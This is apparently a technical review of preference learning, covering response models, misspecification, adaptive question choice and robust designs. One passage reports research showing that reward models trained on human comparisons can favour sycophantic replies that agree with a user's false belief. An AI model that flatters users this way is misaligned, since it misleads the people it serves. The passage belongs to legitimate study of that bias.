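Chan and colleagues measured the probability given to the true reward, while Hong and colleagues measured the distance to it. The same posterior can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the gridworlds, the learner chose among 64 possible rewards between 1 and 4. A posterior that gave 99.99% to the value next to the true one and the remaining 0.01% to the true value would be off by only 0.05, but its log loss would be 9.2, more than twice the prior's.

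The encouraging theorem therefore concerns only the single best estimate, and an interval around that estimate can still miss the truth. When the divergence is small, the error can reach about

√(2 × the number of answers × the divergence)

standard errors. On one-hour questions, the lapsing respondent differs from the Bradley-Terry model by a divergence of only 0.0013. After 100 answers, the estimate is off by half a standard error, which hardly matters. After 2,000 answers, it is off by 2.3, which is why the coverage of her intervals had fallen to 35% by then. To keep the error at half a standard error after 2,000 answers, the divergence would have to be about 20 times smaller. A better response model does improve the estimate, as Hong and colleagues argue, but the model has to keep getting better as the answers accumulate if the intervals are to remain honest.

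### Several people treated as one

Three friends are choosing a holiday. The first ranks the beach first, then the mountains, then the city. The second ranks them mountains, city, beach, and the third ranks them city, beach, mountains. Each always answers according to their ranking. In their pooled answers, the beach beats the mountains, the mountains beat the city and the city beats the beach, each by two to one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three holidays the same reward. After 3,000 answers, the 95% interval for each difference in reward extends only about 0.1 either side of zero. The fitted model therefore implies, with high confidence, that the group is indifferent between the holidays, even though each friend has clear preferences.

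Dong and colleagues divide the misfit of a pooled reward model into two parts. One comes from features that are too crude to tell different options apart, and the other from preference cycles that no single reward can fit. They tested this division on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the features became more detailed, the misfit from crude features fell and the misfit from cycles rose. More features can't worsen the best possible fit, because a reward need not depend on them. But they can reveal disagreements that don't show up in a cruder model, and adding still more features won't remove those disagreements.

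Pooled answers can also give a preference the wrong sign. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example with four replies to a user who holds a false belief. Replies a and b agree with the user, and replies c and d correct the mistake. Annotators prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time, which forms another cycle. Reply a loses to all three others.

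Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one, weighting each reply by how often the language model produces it. The average is +0.32, which favours agreement. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives agreeing replies an average reward 0.07 lower than correcting ones. The reversal comes from the lopsided comparison between b and d. Its log-odds of 3.9 dominate the average, but a Bradley-Terry model can't rate b that far above d without contradicting the preferences for d over c and c over b. The best-fitting model therefore predicts that b beats d only 58% of the time.

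With the same weights, annotators choose the agreeing reply 48% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks the replies in the same order as a simple count of votes. However, it gets the average strength of preference wrong, which is a serious fault if the estimator reports reward gaps as measures of strength but a minor one if it only predicts votes.

The average and the reward gap always have the same sign if the Bradley-Terry model fits the answers. If it doesn't, Shapira and colleagues prove that an average above ε / [δ(1 − δ)] still guarantees a positive reward gap. ε is the model's average error in the choice probabilities between agreeing and correcting replies, and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the example, ε is 17 percentage points and δ is 0.02, so the average would have to exceed about 9. A few very one-sided comparisons are enough to make δ so small that the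 guarantee is useless.

Pooling does not remove a bias that most people share. If annotators tend to like replies that agree with the user, adding more annotators makes the estimate of that bias more precise. Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used prompts in which the user holds or hints at a false belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Some of this gap may reflect tone, because the researchers used different instructions for the two kinds of reply.

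### Replacing total reward in the response model

Some researchers keep the Boltzmann rule, and so still have to choose a β, but they apply the rule to something other than the total reward of the options shown.

One candidate is regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose it for comparisons of short clips in which an agent carries out part of a task. When no chance is involved,

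regret = the value of the starting position − (the reward during the clip + the value of the final position)

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from there.

Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50/50 choice. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

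If people do answer this way, an estimator that treats their answers as comparisons of total reward will find a difference of four units between steps whose true rewards are equal. The estimated reward will therefore favor moving in that direction for its own sake. If somebody then moves the goal, a robot trained on this reward may keep heading for the old location.

Comparisons of total reward can also fail to determine the aim of a task. If every step earns +1 instead of −1, preferences between clips of equal length stay the same, but the best strategy becomes avoiding the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always identifies a reward whose best strategies are correct, while preferences based on total reward sometimes do not.

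They tested both models on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers' preferences about a delivery game, in which reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and strategies learned with it tended to perform better. The travel assistant would gain nothing from switching to the regret model, though, because the two models make the same predictions when two complete plans start from the same point, involve no chance and leave nothing to happen afterwards.

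The regret model assumes that people judge each clip as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. But someone watching a self-driving car take a fast route along a cliff may reject it because she doubts the car's skill. An estimator that assumes perfect driving would underestimate how much she cares about speed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces perfect behaviour in the formula with the behaviour the person expects from the agent.

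To test whether such expectations matter, they showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving safely, another group a video of it crashing, and a control group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The group that saw the crash preferred caution more than the group that saw safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the control group. Of the 259 people recruited, 46 per group remained after attention checks and balancing, and the analysis included only answers they gave with extremely high confidence. This is modest evidence that beliefs about an agent change people's answers, and it doesn't show that the new formula recovers people's rewards.

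In a separate simulation, an agent learned from the preferences of a labeller who might be wrong about how often the agent moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the labeller knew this and −8.5 if the labeller expected perfect execution. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, its average return was higher if the labeller expected perfect execution (3.1) than if the labeller knew the true rate (1.5).

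Habits need a different change, because they make a person's mistakes repeat. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a commuter takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The usual Boltzmann model, given her known wish to arrive quickly, still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the rule to whole policies, meaning complete plans for what to do in every situation:

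P(policy) ∝ exp(β × the policy's expected total reward)

The four days are then evidence about which policy she follows, so the model predicts the longer route again.

This change could prevent much overconfidence when the reward is unknown. In a simplified version, a commuter has two routes that differ by one unit of reward. She settles on one with Boltzmann probabilities at a β of 1 and never reconsiders. Ten mornings on the same route then count as one decision, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that she values that route more. The usual model treats them as ten independent decisions and gives odds of 22,000 to 1.

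Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. It predicted the players' actions far better than the usual Boltzmann model and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. But the reward in the game was known, so the test shows only that the model predicts behaviour well. Laidlaw and Dragan hope it will also improve estimates of unknown rewards. None of these three studies estimated an interval for a person's reward, so they do not show how much the alternative models would improve coverage.

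## Why optimally chosen questions can make the confidence worse

People tire of answering questions, so an estimator that can choose its questions usually selects the ones it expects to be most informative. It uses the response model to predict which those are. If the model is wrong, the estimator may select the questions where the model's errors distort the estimate most. The result can be both more confident and less accurate than an estimate based on plainer questions.

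### How an estimator scores a question

The usual score is the expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, describe it as the dominant criterion for adaptive questioning in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences. For a question q,

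expected information gain = H(answer to q) − the average over possible preferences of H(answer to q, given those preferences)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. A question scores well if its answer is hard to predict now but would be easy for someone who knew the person's preferences. A question that the person would answer at random scores zero, because knowing their preferences would not help to predict the answer.

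An older criterion, D-optimal design, works with the weights directly. It picks the question that most increases the determinant of

M = the sum over questions of β² × p(1 − p) × xxᵀ

where x is the difference in features and p is the predicted chance of choosing the first option. M is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which sets the width of the posterior. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two of them, and a larger determinant means a smaller volume. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, list several recent methods for collecting human preferences that use this criterion. In linear regression with normal noise, Sloman and colleagues show, the question with the highest expected information gain is also the D-optimal one. For choices between two options the two criteria roughly agree once the posterior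 is narrow.

Both scores are computed from the response model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out that expected information gain uses the model twice, to predict the answers and to work out what each answer would imply. D-optimal design uses it through p(1 − p), the variance an answer should have if the model is right. It therefore minimises the uncertainty the estimator will report, which may be very different from the uncertainty it should report.

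### One question with two hypotheses

Suppose the travel assistant has two equally likely hypotheses about a user. Under the first, plan A is better than plan B by five units of reward, and under the second it is worse by five. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives her a 99.3% chance of choosing the plan she prefers. Before she answers, the assistant considers both choices equally likely, so the entropy of her answer is 1 bit. If it knew which hypothesis was true, only 0.06 bits would remain. The expected information gain is therefore 0.94 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a question with two answers.

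Now suppose she lapses on a tenth of questions. She then chooses the plan she prefers 94.4% of the time, and her answer carries only 0.69 bits. The assistant gains less than that because it treats her choice as odds of 148 to 1 in favour of the matching hypothesis, when it should count as only 17 to 1. Its gain, measured as the average rise in the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the true hypothesis, is 0.59 bits.

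The gap between promise and result grows as the question gets easier.

| Reward difference under the two hypotheses | Bits the assistant expects | Bits with a correct reading | Bits the assistant gains | Odds it states | Odds the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| ±3 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| ±5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 148 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
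| ±8 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 3,000 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| ±15 | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 3.3 million to 1 | 19 to 1 |

From this list, the assistant would pick the question in the last row, the only one that leaves it worse off on average than asking nothing. One in 20 answers to that question is wrong, and the assistant treats each wrong answer as near-certain proof of the wrong hypothesis. Picking a question from the list at random would probably have been better.

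The damage comes from using the same wrong model to choose the question and to interpret the answer. Easy questions aren't bad in themselves, since an assistant that allowed for lapses would also gain most from them.

### A session that settles on the wrong weight

With a continuous weight, the optimal rule goes wrong more gradually. Suppose the assistant is estimating the weight that the lapsing respondent puts on an hour. The true weight is 1, and the assistant fixes β at 1. It can offer her two plans whose durations differ by any number of hours, x. If its current estimate is ŵ, an answer should add x² × p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p = σ(ŵx) and σ is the logistic function. As when choosing whom to ask, this amount is greatest when ŵx is about 2.4, where the model gives her a 92% chance of picking the faster plan.

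Suppose the assistant starts with the right weight, asks its questions in large batches, and after each batch refits the weight to the newest answers. The model predicts that in every batch she will choose the faster plan 91.7% of the time.

| Batch | Difference in hours | How often she picks the faster plan | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 87.5% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 90.6% | 0.76 |
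| 3 | 3.14 | 91.3% | 0.75 |
| Eventually | 3.26 | 91.7% | 0.74 |

She makes more mistakes than the model predicts, so the estimate falls. At the lower estimate, the assistant judges a difference of 2.4 hours too hard and tries a longer one, which lowers the estimate again. The value a wrong model settles on depends on the stakes, and here the assistant also chooses the stakes, moving towards a level where the distortion is larger. If it had asked only one-hour questions, its estimate would have settled at 0.89.

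The process ends when she picks the faster plan exactly as often as the model predicts. From then on, every question has the same difficulty and the model fits the answers perfectly. An assistant that looked only at her latest answers would find nothing wrong.

After 200 answers, the optimal questions, asked at the settled difference of 3.26 hours, give half the standard error of one-hour questions (0.08 against 0.16) but more than double the error in the centre (0.26 against 0.11). By the usual normal approximation, nominal 95% intervals contain the true weight about 8% of the time with the optimal questions and 89% with the one-hour questions. (An exact count of the possible answers, with intervals of 1.96 estimated standard errors either side, raises the first figure to about 14% and leaves the second unchanged.) These figures assume that the assistant already knows the settled difference.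 In a live session it uses some of its questions finding it, so coverage after 200 answers would probably be higher, but coverage still falls towards zero as answers accumulate.

In a short session the optimal questions may still be the better choice. An estimate's typical error combines its scatter with the error in its centre. By the same approximation, the typical error is smaller with the optimal questions for roughly the first 60 answers, and smaller with the plain questions after that. An assistant that only needs a rough figure from 20 answers could reasonably use the optimal rule, provided it doesn't take the stated interval literally.

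The rule settles only if the respondent lapses on less than about 17% of questions. A respondent who lapses on a fifth of them picks the faster plan at most 90% of the time, however large the difference, so the assistant never reaches its 92% target. Each batch lowers the estimate and lengthens the next difference, eventually by about 9% per batch, until the assistant runs out of longer trips to offer.

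The rule underestimates her weight relative to her noise. If the assistant used it separately for time and for money, both weights would be estimated at 74% of their true values, so the value of an hour would still be correct. Fixed questions with unequal stakes do worse, valuing her hour at $27 instead of $20. The underestimate causes errors when the scale comes from another source. For example, if the assistant combined a money weight of 0.89 per $20, from an old survey that asked only about $20 differences, with a time weight of 0.74 from the adaptive session, it would value her hour at $17.

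Lowering the assumed β would not help in this example. With β = 0.5, the estimated weight would double to compensate, and the assistant would ask the same questions.

### Adaptive and random questions in simulations

Sloman and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in more realistic models. They studied active learning bias ("active learning" is the machine-learning term for adaptive questioning). This bias is the extra prediction error of a model trained on adaptively chosen questions, relative to the best-fitting version of the same model. The two are compared on how well they predict answers across the whole range of questions that matter.

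The first experiments used regression, where the learner chooses a value of x between 0 and 100 and observes a noisy y. In the main test, the true relationship was quadratic, and each of the 1,000 simulated experiments had 100 observations. For learners that fitted a quadratic or cubic curve, adaptive questions reduced the prediction error faster than random ones. For a learner that fitted a straight line, adaptive questions led to a larger final error than random ones.

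For example, if a relationship is a straight line, the best way to estimate its slope is to measure only at the two ends of the range. But if y is really x², a line fitted only to the ends is too high everywhere between them, and its average squared error over the range is six times that of the best straight line. Random questions would have included points in the middle, which would have pulled the line down.

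The second set of experiments was about preferences. Sloman and colleagues generated 200 gambles, each with some chance of winning one amount and otherwise losing another, and simulated people who accepted or refused them. The learner assumed expected utility theory in a simple form, in which a gamble with probability p of winning G and otherwise losing L is worth

p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

and the chance of accepting it is a logistic function of that value. The learner had to estimate α, which lies between 0 and 1 and says how much the size of the amounts matters. When the simulated people followed this theory, adaptive and random questions led to equally good predictions in the end, and the adaptive ones got there faster.

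The other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better. They distorted the probabilities and gave losses up to twice the weight of gains, and the researchers set these people's parameters so that no value of α could reproduce their choices. After 100 questions, the learner that chose its questions predicted answers to the full set of 200 gambles worse than the learner that asked questions at random.

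Suppose someone counts losses double but otherwise takes amounts and probabilities at face value. An even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 is worth −2.5 to her, so she accepts it about 8% of the time. Expected utility theory can't give this gamble a negative value, whatever α is. The closest it can get is α = 0, which predicts that she accepts half the time. But at α = 0 the amounts no longer matter, so the learner would expect her to accept a 40% chance of winning $50, with a 60% chance of losing $1, only 45% of the time, when she almost always would. A learner that asks mainly about gambles of the first kind will therefore get the second kind badly wrong, while one that selects gambles at random will see both kinds and settle on a compromise.

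### Why assuming more noise helps

Sloman and colleagues found that the bias grew with the degree of misspecification, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true answers and the best-fitting model, though the pattern was weaker for the gambles than for the regressions. In the regressions, the bias grew because a lopsided set of questions does more harm when the model is worse, however those questions were chosen. The researchers saw the same pattern when they simply restricted the range of x. They had expected worse models to do more harm by leading the learner to choose worse questions, but that can't explain the regression results. In linear regression the best questions depend only on the assumed model and the prior, so the learner can choose them all before seeing any answers. Every learner with the same model therefore asked the same questions, however wrong the model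 was.

Assuming more noise reduced the harm. When the regression learner assumed a noise level ten times the true one, adaptive questions did almost exactly as well as random ones. A learner that assumes more noise makes less certain predictions and also picks slightly different questions, so either change could explain the improvement. To separate the two, the researchers kept the high noise level for interpreting the answers but gave the learner the questions chosen under the low one. The benefit was nearly identical, so almost all of it came from the less certain predictions.

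For the gambles, lowering the equivalent of β from 1 to 0.1 also reduced the bias. This could work because α is confined between 0 and 1 and can't grow to cancel the change. The same approach would do nothing for the travel assistant. In a further test, yes-or-no answers came from a quadratic rule, but the learner assumed a linear one. Assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it.

Assuming that answers are noisier can therefore give an estimator some protection against the overconfidence that adaptive questions can cause, without changing which questions it asks. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that each answer then has less influence on the estimate, which gives up some of the efficiency that adaptive questions were supposed to provide. They held the assumed noise level constant throughout, so their results don't show what would happen if the learner estimated it along with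 everything else.

These results all concern prediction error, not interval coverage. The score they used is the negative log-likelihood of the answers, so it penalises misplaced confidence, but it does not distinguish estimates that are in the wrong place from estimates that are too narrow. The 8% coverage in the lapsing example is more direct evidence about intervals, but it comes from a single respondent we invented.

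### Moral preferences that change or don't fit

Some preferences violate the assumptions of adaptive questioning in several ways at once. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) discuss a study in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions a day on ten days, including six that were repeated every day. On some of the repeated questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice. For many participants, the weights on features such as years of life gained also changed noticeably from day to day.

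Keswani and colleagues simulated such people and compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One asked about the pairs that were closest to a tie under its current model, and the other chose questions to maximise expected information gain. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features. The study then measured how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 further choices, and the results depended on which of the model's assumptions was wrong.

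| What was wrong | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Noise added after the person weighs up the options | Better, if chosen by expected information gain |
| Preferences change early, with few features | Better, if chosen by expected information gain, after a short recovery |
| A few interactions between features that the model leaves out | Better |
| Many missing features or interactions | About the same |
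| Weights vary at random from question to question | About the same, unless the variation is small |
| Preferences change late, with many features | About the same or worse |

In the first row, the noise has a fixed size, so a question with a larger difference between the options gets a more reliable answer, as under the Boltzmann rule. If the weights themselves vary, the noise grows in proportion to the difference between the options. Doubling every difference between two patients then doubles both the average preference and its variation, so the answer is no more reliable. In that case, an adaptive method gains little by looking for questions of the right difficulty.

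When preferences changed, the adaptive methods performed worse because they had chosen their questions based on answers that no longer held. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, they often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse. They would have recovered eventually, but people use adaptive methods because they can't ask many questions.

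These simulations are less worrying than the experiments with gambles. A badly wrong model usually removed the advantage of adaptive questions but did not make them worse than random ones. However, Keswani and colleagues counted only correct predictions, which would not show the harm in a method that predicts as many choices correctly as random questioning does but reports a much narrower interval.

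### Where adaptive questions still win

A defender of adaptive questioning can blame all these failures on the model. When the model is correct, adaptive questioning has an advantage, often a large one. If the travel assistant's user never lapsed, the assistant would need fewer than half as many answers with questions at the optimal difficulty as with one-hour questions to reach the same precision, and its intervals would have the right coverage.

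Choosing questions well can save a lot of time when each one is slow to answer. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) simulated people choosing between settings of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that assists walking. To predict preferences with 10% error, the system needed an estimated 958 random questions, 563 chosen by expected information gain, or 413 chosen by a method that also considers how each answer will improve later questions. Since a real user would need about two minutes to try each new setting, the look-ahead method would save them about 18 hours compared with random questions.

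The system didn't need an exactly correct model. It estimated β instead of fixing it, and it could learn curved reward functions. After 1,000 questions, its error stayed between 6% and 8% for simulated users generated from four families of functions, only one of which matched its assumptions. But the error rose sharply when the system lacked a feature that the users cared about. Even without missing features, choosing questions by expected information gain did worse than choosing them at random when the outcomes had the most dimensions, and on pairs where one option was clearly better. Park and Collins suggest that in many dimensions this method tends to choose questions from regions where the model has little data and its predictions conflict. They have not yet tested the system on people.

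Zhao and Jun tested their method on a public dataset of human judgments about which of two language model replies is more helpful or harmless. The method picks the pair for which the model is least sure which reply is better. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-back judgments more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design started well but then stalled. Real annotators surely don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so this suggests that adaptive questions can work despite ordinary misspecification when the aim is to predict which reply wins. The test didn't examine stated confidence.

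Adaptively chosen questions can also fail when the model of how people answer is correct. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, study prompt routing, which means sending each request to the language model likely to answer it best. In their simulations, a system made 1,000 comparisons between three or five language models and then recommended one for each type of request. Three existing rules for choosing informative comparisons did poorly when the system fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the answers together, and sometimes did worse than picking pairs uniformly at random. This happened in scenarios where the simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model. Roy and colleagues suggest that the rules optimize for the wrong goal because they were designed for other tasks, such as earning the most reward while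 still learning.

Roy and colleagues' own rule picks each pair with a probability proportional to p(1 − p), so close contests come up more often but every pair keeps some chance. It usually beat uniform sampling, including in a scenario where no set of Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce the judges' choices. They also add a safeguard that the travel assistant lacks. They decide in advance how much each pair should count towards the scores, then give more weight to answers about pairs that the rule rarely picks, so that the value being estimated doesn't depend on which pairs the system picks most often.

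They also replayed three collections of real comparisons. On the two older ones, 100 comparisons chosen by their rule gave much better predictions than 100 random ones, reaching nearly 80% accuracy on the first. On the newest, which covered five strong recent models, neither approach did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons. When all the models are closely matched, the rule selects comparisons almost uniformly, so it performs about as well as random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which tests adaptive selection in the training of language models, similarly notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when a model has already learned a great deal in earlier training.

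Some of these differences probably come from what the questions were meant to find out. Close contests are a sensible choice for finding out which of two options is better, and in them a lapsing respondent is hard to tell from one who never lapses. When the aim is to estimate how much better one option is, the optimal rule selects questions that the respondent should get right 92% of the time, where her lapses distort the estimate much more. A method can therefore be good at identifying the better option and still give poor intervals for the strength of a preference.

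Even with a correct model, some statistical guarantees no longer hold when the choice of questions depends on earlier answers. Zhao and Jun note that the confidence bound they use, like many similar ones, has this limitation. The version of their method that comes with a proof therefore asks all the chosen questions again and fits the final model only to the new answers. A Bayesian posterior doesn't need this precaution if the response model is right, because the probability of an answer, given the person's preferences, doesn't depend on why the estimator asked the question. If the model is wrong, repeating the questions doesn't help. The lapsing respondent would answer the second round of 3.26-hour questions just as she answered the first, and the assistant would arrive at 0.74 again.

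## Choosing questions and deciding when to stop if the model may be wrong

An estimator whose response model may be wrong can use different questions, include likely errors in the model, or require more evidence before acting. Changing the questions takes the least effort.

### Random questions and milder questions

The simplest precaution is to mix the optimal questions with random ones, drawn from the decisions the estimate will be used for. For the travel assistant, those are pairs of trips it sells. In the example of a straight line fitted to a curve, measuring only at the two ends gave six times the average squared error of the best line. Taking half the measurements at random points along the range instead reduces the error to 2.25 times that of the best line, but makes the slope's standard error 22% larger.

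Random questions help much less when the respondent lapses. Suppose the trips on sale differ by one hour, and the assistant alternates random pairs with optimal ones. Its estimate of her weight settles at 0.78, compared with 0.74 for optimal questions alone and 0.89 for one-hour questions alone. Each question affects the estimate in proportion to its difference in hours, so questions with long differences still dominate. The assistant could weight each answer by how common such a question is among real trips, but then the optimal questions would hardly count and the assistant would lose their efficiency.

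Avoiding extreme questions works better for her. If the assistant never asks about differences of more than two hours, its standard error after 200 answers is 0.10 instead of 0.08, and its 95% intervals contain the true weight about 62% of the time instead of 8%. That is still poor coverage, but the cap loses little precision and the assistant doesn't have to know how often she lapses.

Questions can also be confusing. When two options differ in many ways, people attend to some differences and ignore others. Merker and colleagues had their robot tell the user which features to focus on in each question. The response model then uses the usual β for those features and sets β to zero for the others. In their user study, these explanations and the method's correction for neglected features each improved the estimated rewards, and using both helped more than using either alone.

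The zeros also rest on the assumption that the user judges only the feature she was asked about. If a user is asked to judge only the distance to a person but also notices that one path goes close to a laptop, the model still attributes her whole choice to the distance to the person. It is safer to offer paths that differ only in the feature the question is about.

### Learning the errors along with the preferences

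A more thorough remedy is to put the errors into the response model. For the lapsing respondent, the assistant could use

P(faster plan) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × logistic(w × x)

and learn the lapse rate λ together with the weight w. Questions with a single difference in hours can't separate the two, because a lower weight and a higher lapse rate predict the same share of choices. Two differences can. At eight hours, nearly every mistake is a lapse, so those answers measure λ, and answers about two-hour differences then measure w.

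With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of the weight is about 0.21. The plain Bradley-Terry model would give a standard error of 0.10 after 200 two-hour questions, but its interval would be centered on 0.84 instead of 1. The plain model's typical error is still slightly smaller at this point, 0.19 against 0.21, and it remains smaller until about 280 answers. In a short session, learning the lapse rate therefore gives a more reliable interval but not a more accurate estimate.

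Some errors have to be described by a curve instead of one number. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) studies people who distort probabilities, like the traveller who treats a 5% risk as 12%. Its method keeps one set of plausible curves for how much a person values gains and losses, and another for how she distorts probabilities. It chooses questions that shrink both sets, then judges a financial risk by the worst case among the curves that remain.

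A method that keeps a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities can't overstate how likely any of them is. But if it permanently discards possibilities, a single careless answer can eliminate the true one, so it needs to allow for such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic questions and answers.

### New scores for choosing questions

Several recent methods keep a simple response model and change the score that ranks the questions. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) start by dividing a model's squared prediction error into three parts. The first comes from the model's form, and no data can remove it. The second comes from the gap between the current fit and the best fit the model allows. The third depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction. If they point in opposite directions,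 they partly cancel, which the paper calls de-amplification.

Their score multiplies three factors:

score = expected information gain × [1 − c × (mismatch after the question / mismatch before it)] × logistic(disagreement − τ)

The mismatch is the distance between the questions asked so far and the questions that matter, so the middle factor favours representative questions. For the last factor, the method trains a second model that fits the same answers but makes different predictions from the first, and favours questions where the two predictions differ by more than τ. A large difference alone doesn't show that the errors will cancel, so the support for this factor is mainly experimental.

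Tang and colleagues tested the score on three problems that didn't involve preferences: fitting a line to a curve, locating the source of a signal, and measuring a drug in the blood. When the model was wrong, the full score led to smaller prediction errors than random questions, expected information gain alone, or the first two factors. But in the last two tests, it also chose the least representative questions of any method, so representativeness can't explain its advantage there.

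Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how the estimator learns from an answer as well as which question it asks. They replace the likelihood with a loss, a number that is larger when a hypothesis fits an answer badly:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(−ω × loss)

The constant ω sets how much each answer counts. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and ω is 1, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary posterior. The Gibbs expected information gain measures how far a question is expected to move the Gibbs posterior from the prior, and gives less influence to answers that look contaminated.

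In one of their four test problems, Barlas and colleagues estimated a simulated agent's preferences from ten choices between pairs of baskets of goods. They used the log-likelihood with ω = 0.6, which counts each answer as six-tenths of an answer. The loss that generally dealt best with outliers doesn't work for choices, because it requires a derivative with respect to the answer. The errors were low whether the response model was right or wrong.

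They also compared their method with Tang and colleagues' score. On a drug-measurement problem with outliers or the wrong noise distribution, that score led to much larger errors than the other methods did. Although it worked well with the wrong curve, it evidently doesn't work well for every kind of misspecification.

The question with two hypotheses about the lapsing respondent shows what ω = 0.6 does and doesn't fix. The table gives each question's Gibbs score and the assistant's actual information gain from the answer, in bits.

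| Reward difference under the two hypotheses | Gibbs score, ω = 0.6 | Real gain, full weight | Real gain, ω = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ±5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| ±8 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| ±15 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.35 |

Giving each answer less weight turns the loss in the last row into a gain, entirely by changing how the assistant interprets the answer. The question in that row still scores highest, although the one at ±5 would yield twice as much.

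Choosing ω is also difficult because it must be set before any answers arrive, and Barlas and colleagues note that few methods exist for doing so. In their drug test, a low ω helped when the model was wrong but slowed learning when the model was right.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* derives a similar adjustment from a game. The estimator chooses a question, and an imagined opponent then picks the worst way for the answers to arise, within a set average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the assumed model. The best reply to this opponent is to raise the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1. When α is close to 1, the score for a question is approximately

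expected information gain − (1 − α)/2 × the variance of the information gained

so the method avoids questions that might teach either a great deal or very little.

This penalty wouldn't protect the assistant from the question at ±15, because the variance is computed under the assumed model, in which the respondent is almost certain to answer correctly and provide a full bit. The Kullback-Leibler limit has a similar weakness, because the divergence rises sharply when the opponent makes events more likely that are nearly impossible under the model. Her lapses count for 0.07 toward the opponent's limit at ±5 but 0.55 at ±15. The worst case within a modest limit therefore leaves out lapses on easy questions, which do the most harm. Including a lapse rate in the model would account for them directly.

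The paper tested its method on linear regression and on A/B testing, which compares two versions of something by trying each on a different group. Lower values of α improved coverage in both. With optimal designs, the best α reduced the average error by about 4% in the regression and by a third in the A/B test. The method has not been tested on preference data. The value of α also has to be chosen in advance, based on how much one trusts the model.

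### Questions for biased judges

Developers often replace some human answers with those of a language model judge, which is cheaper but may have its own biases. Correcting the judge against human answers beforehand isn't always enough. Suppose a judge favors long replies. In a balanced sample, the longer reply is as likely to be polite as rude, so this bias doesn't affect the estimated value of politeness. If adaptive questioning then picks mostly pairs in which the polite reply is longer, the bias will inflate that estimate.

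Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together. They assume that human answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the judge's log-odds equal the human log-odds plus a weighted sum of bias features. The information about the human reward is then

effective information = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

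A is the information the answers would give if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. The formula subtracts any information that could equally be a sign of bias.

Suppose the assistant tries to learn two things about the user who tends to tap left: her preference for the faster plan and her preference for the left side. If the faster plan is always on the left, the overlap is complete and her answers provide no effective information about her preference for the faster plan. If it is on the left in 90% of close questions, about 36% of the apparent information remains. Putting it on each side equally often removes the overlap and has no downside.

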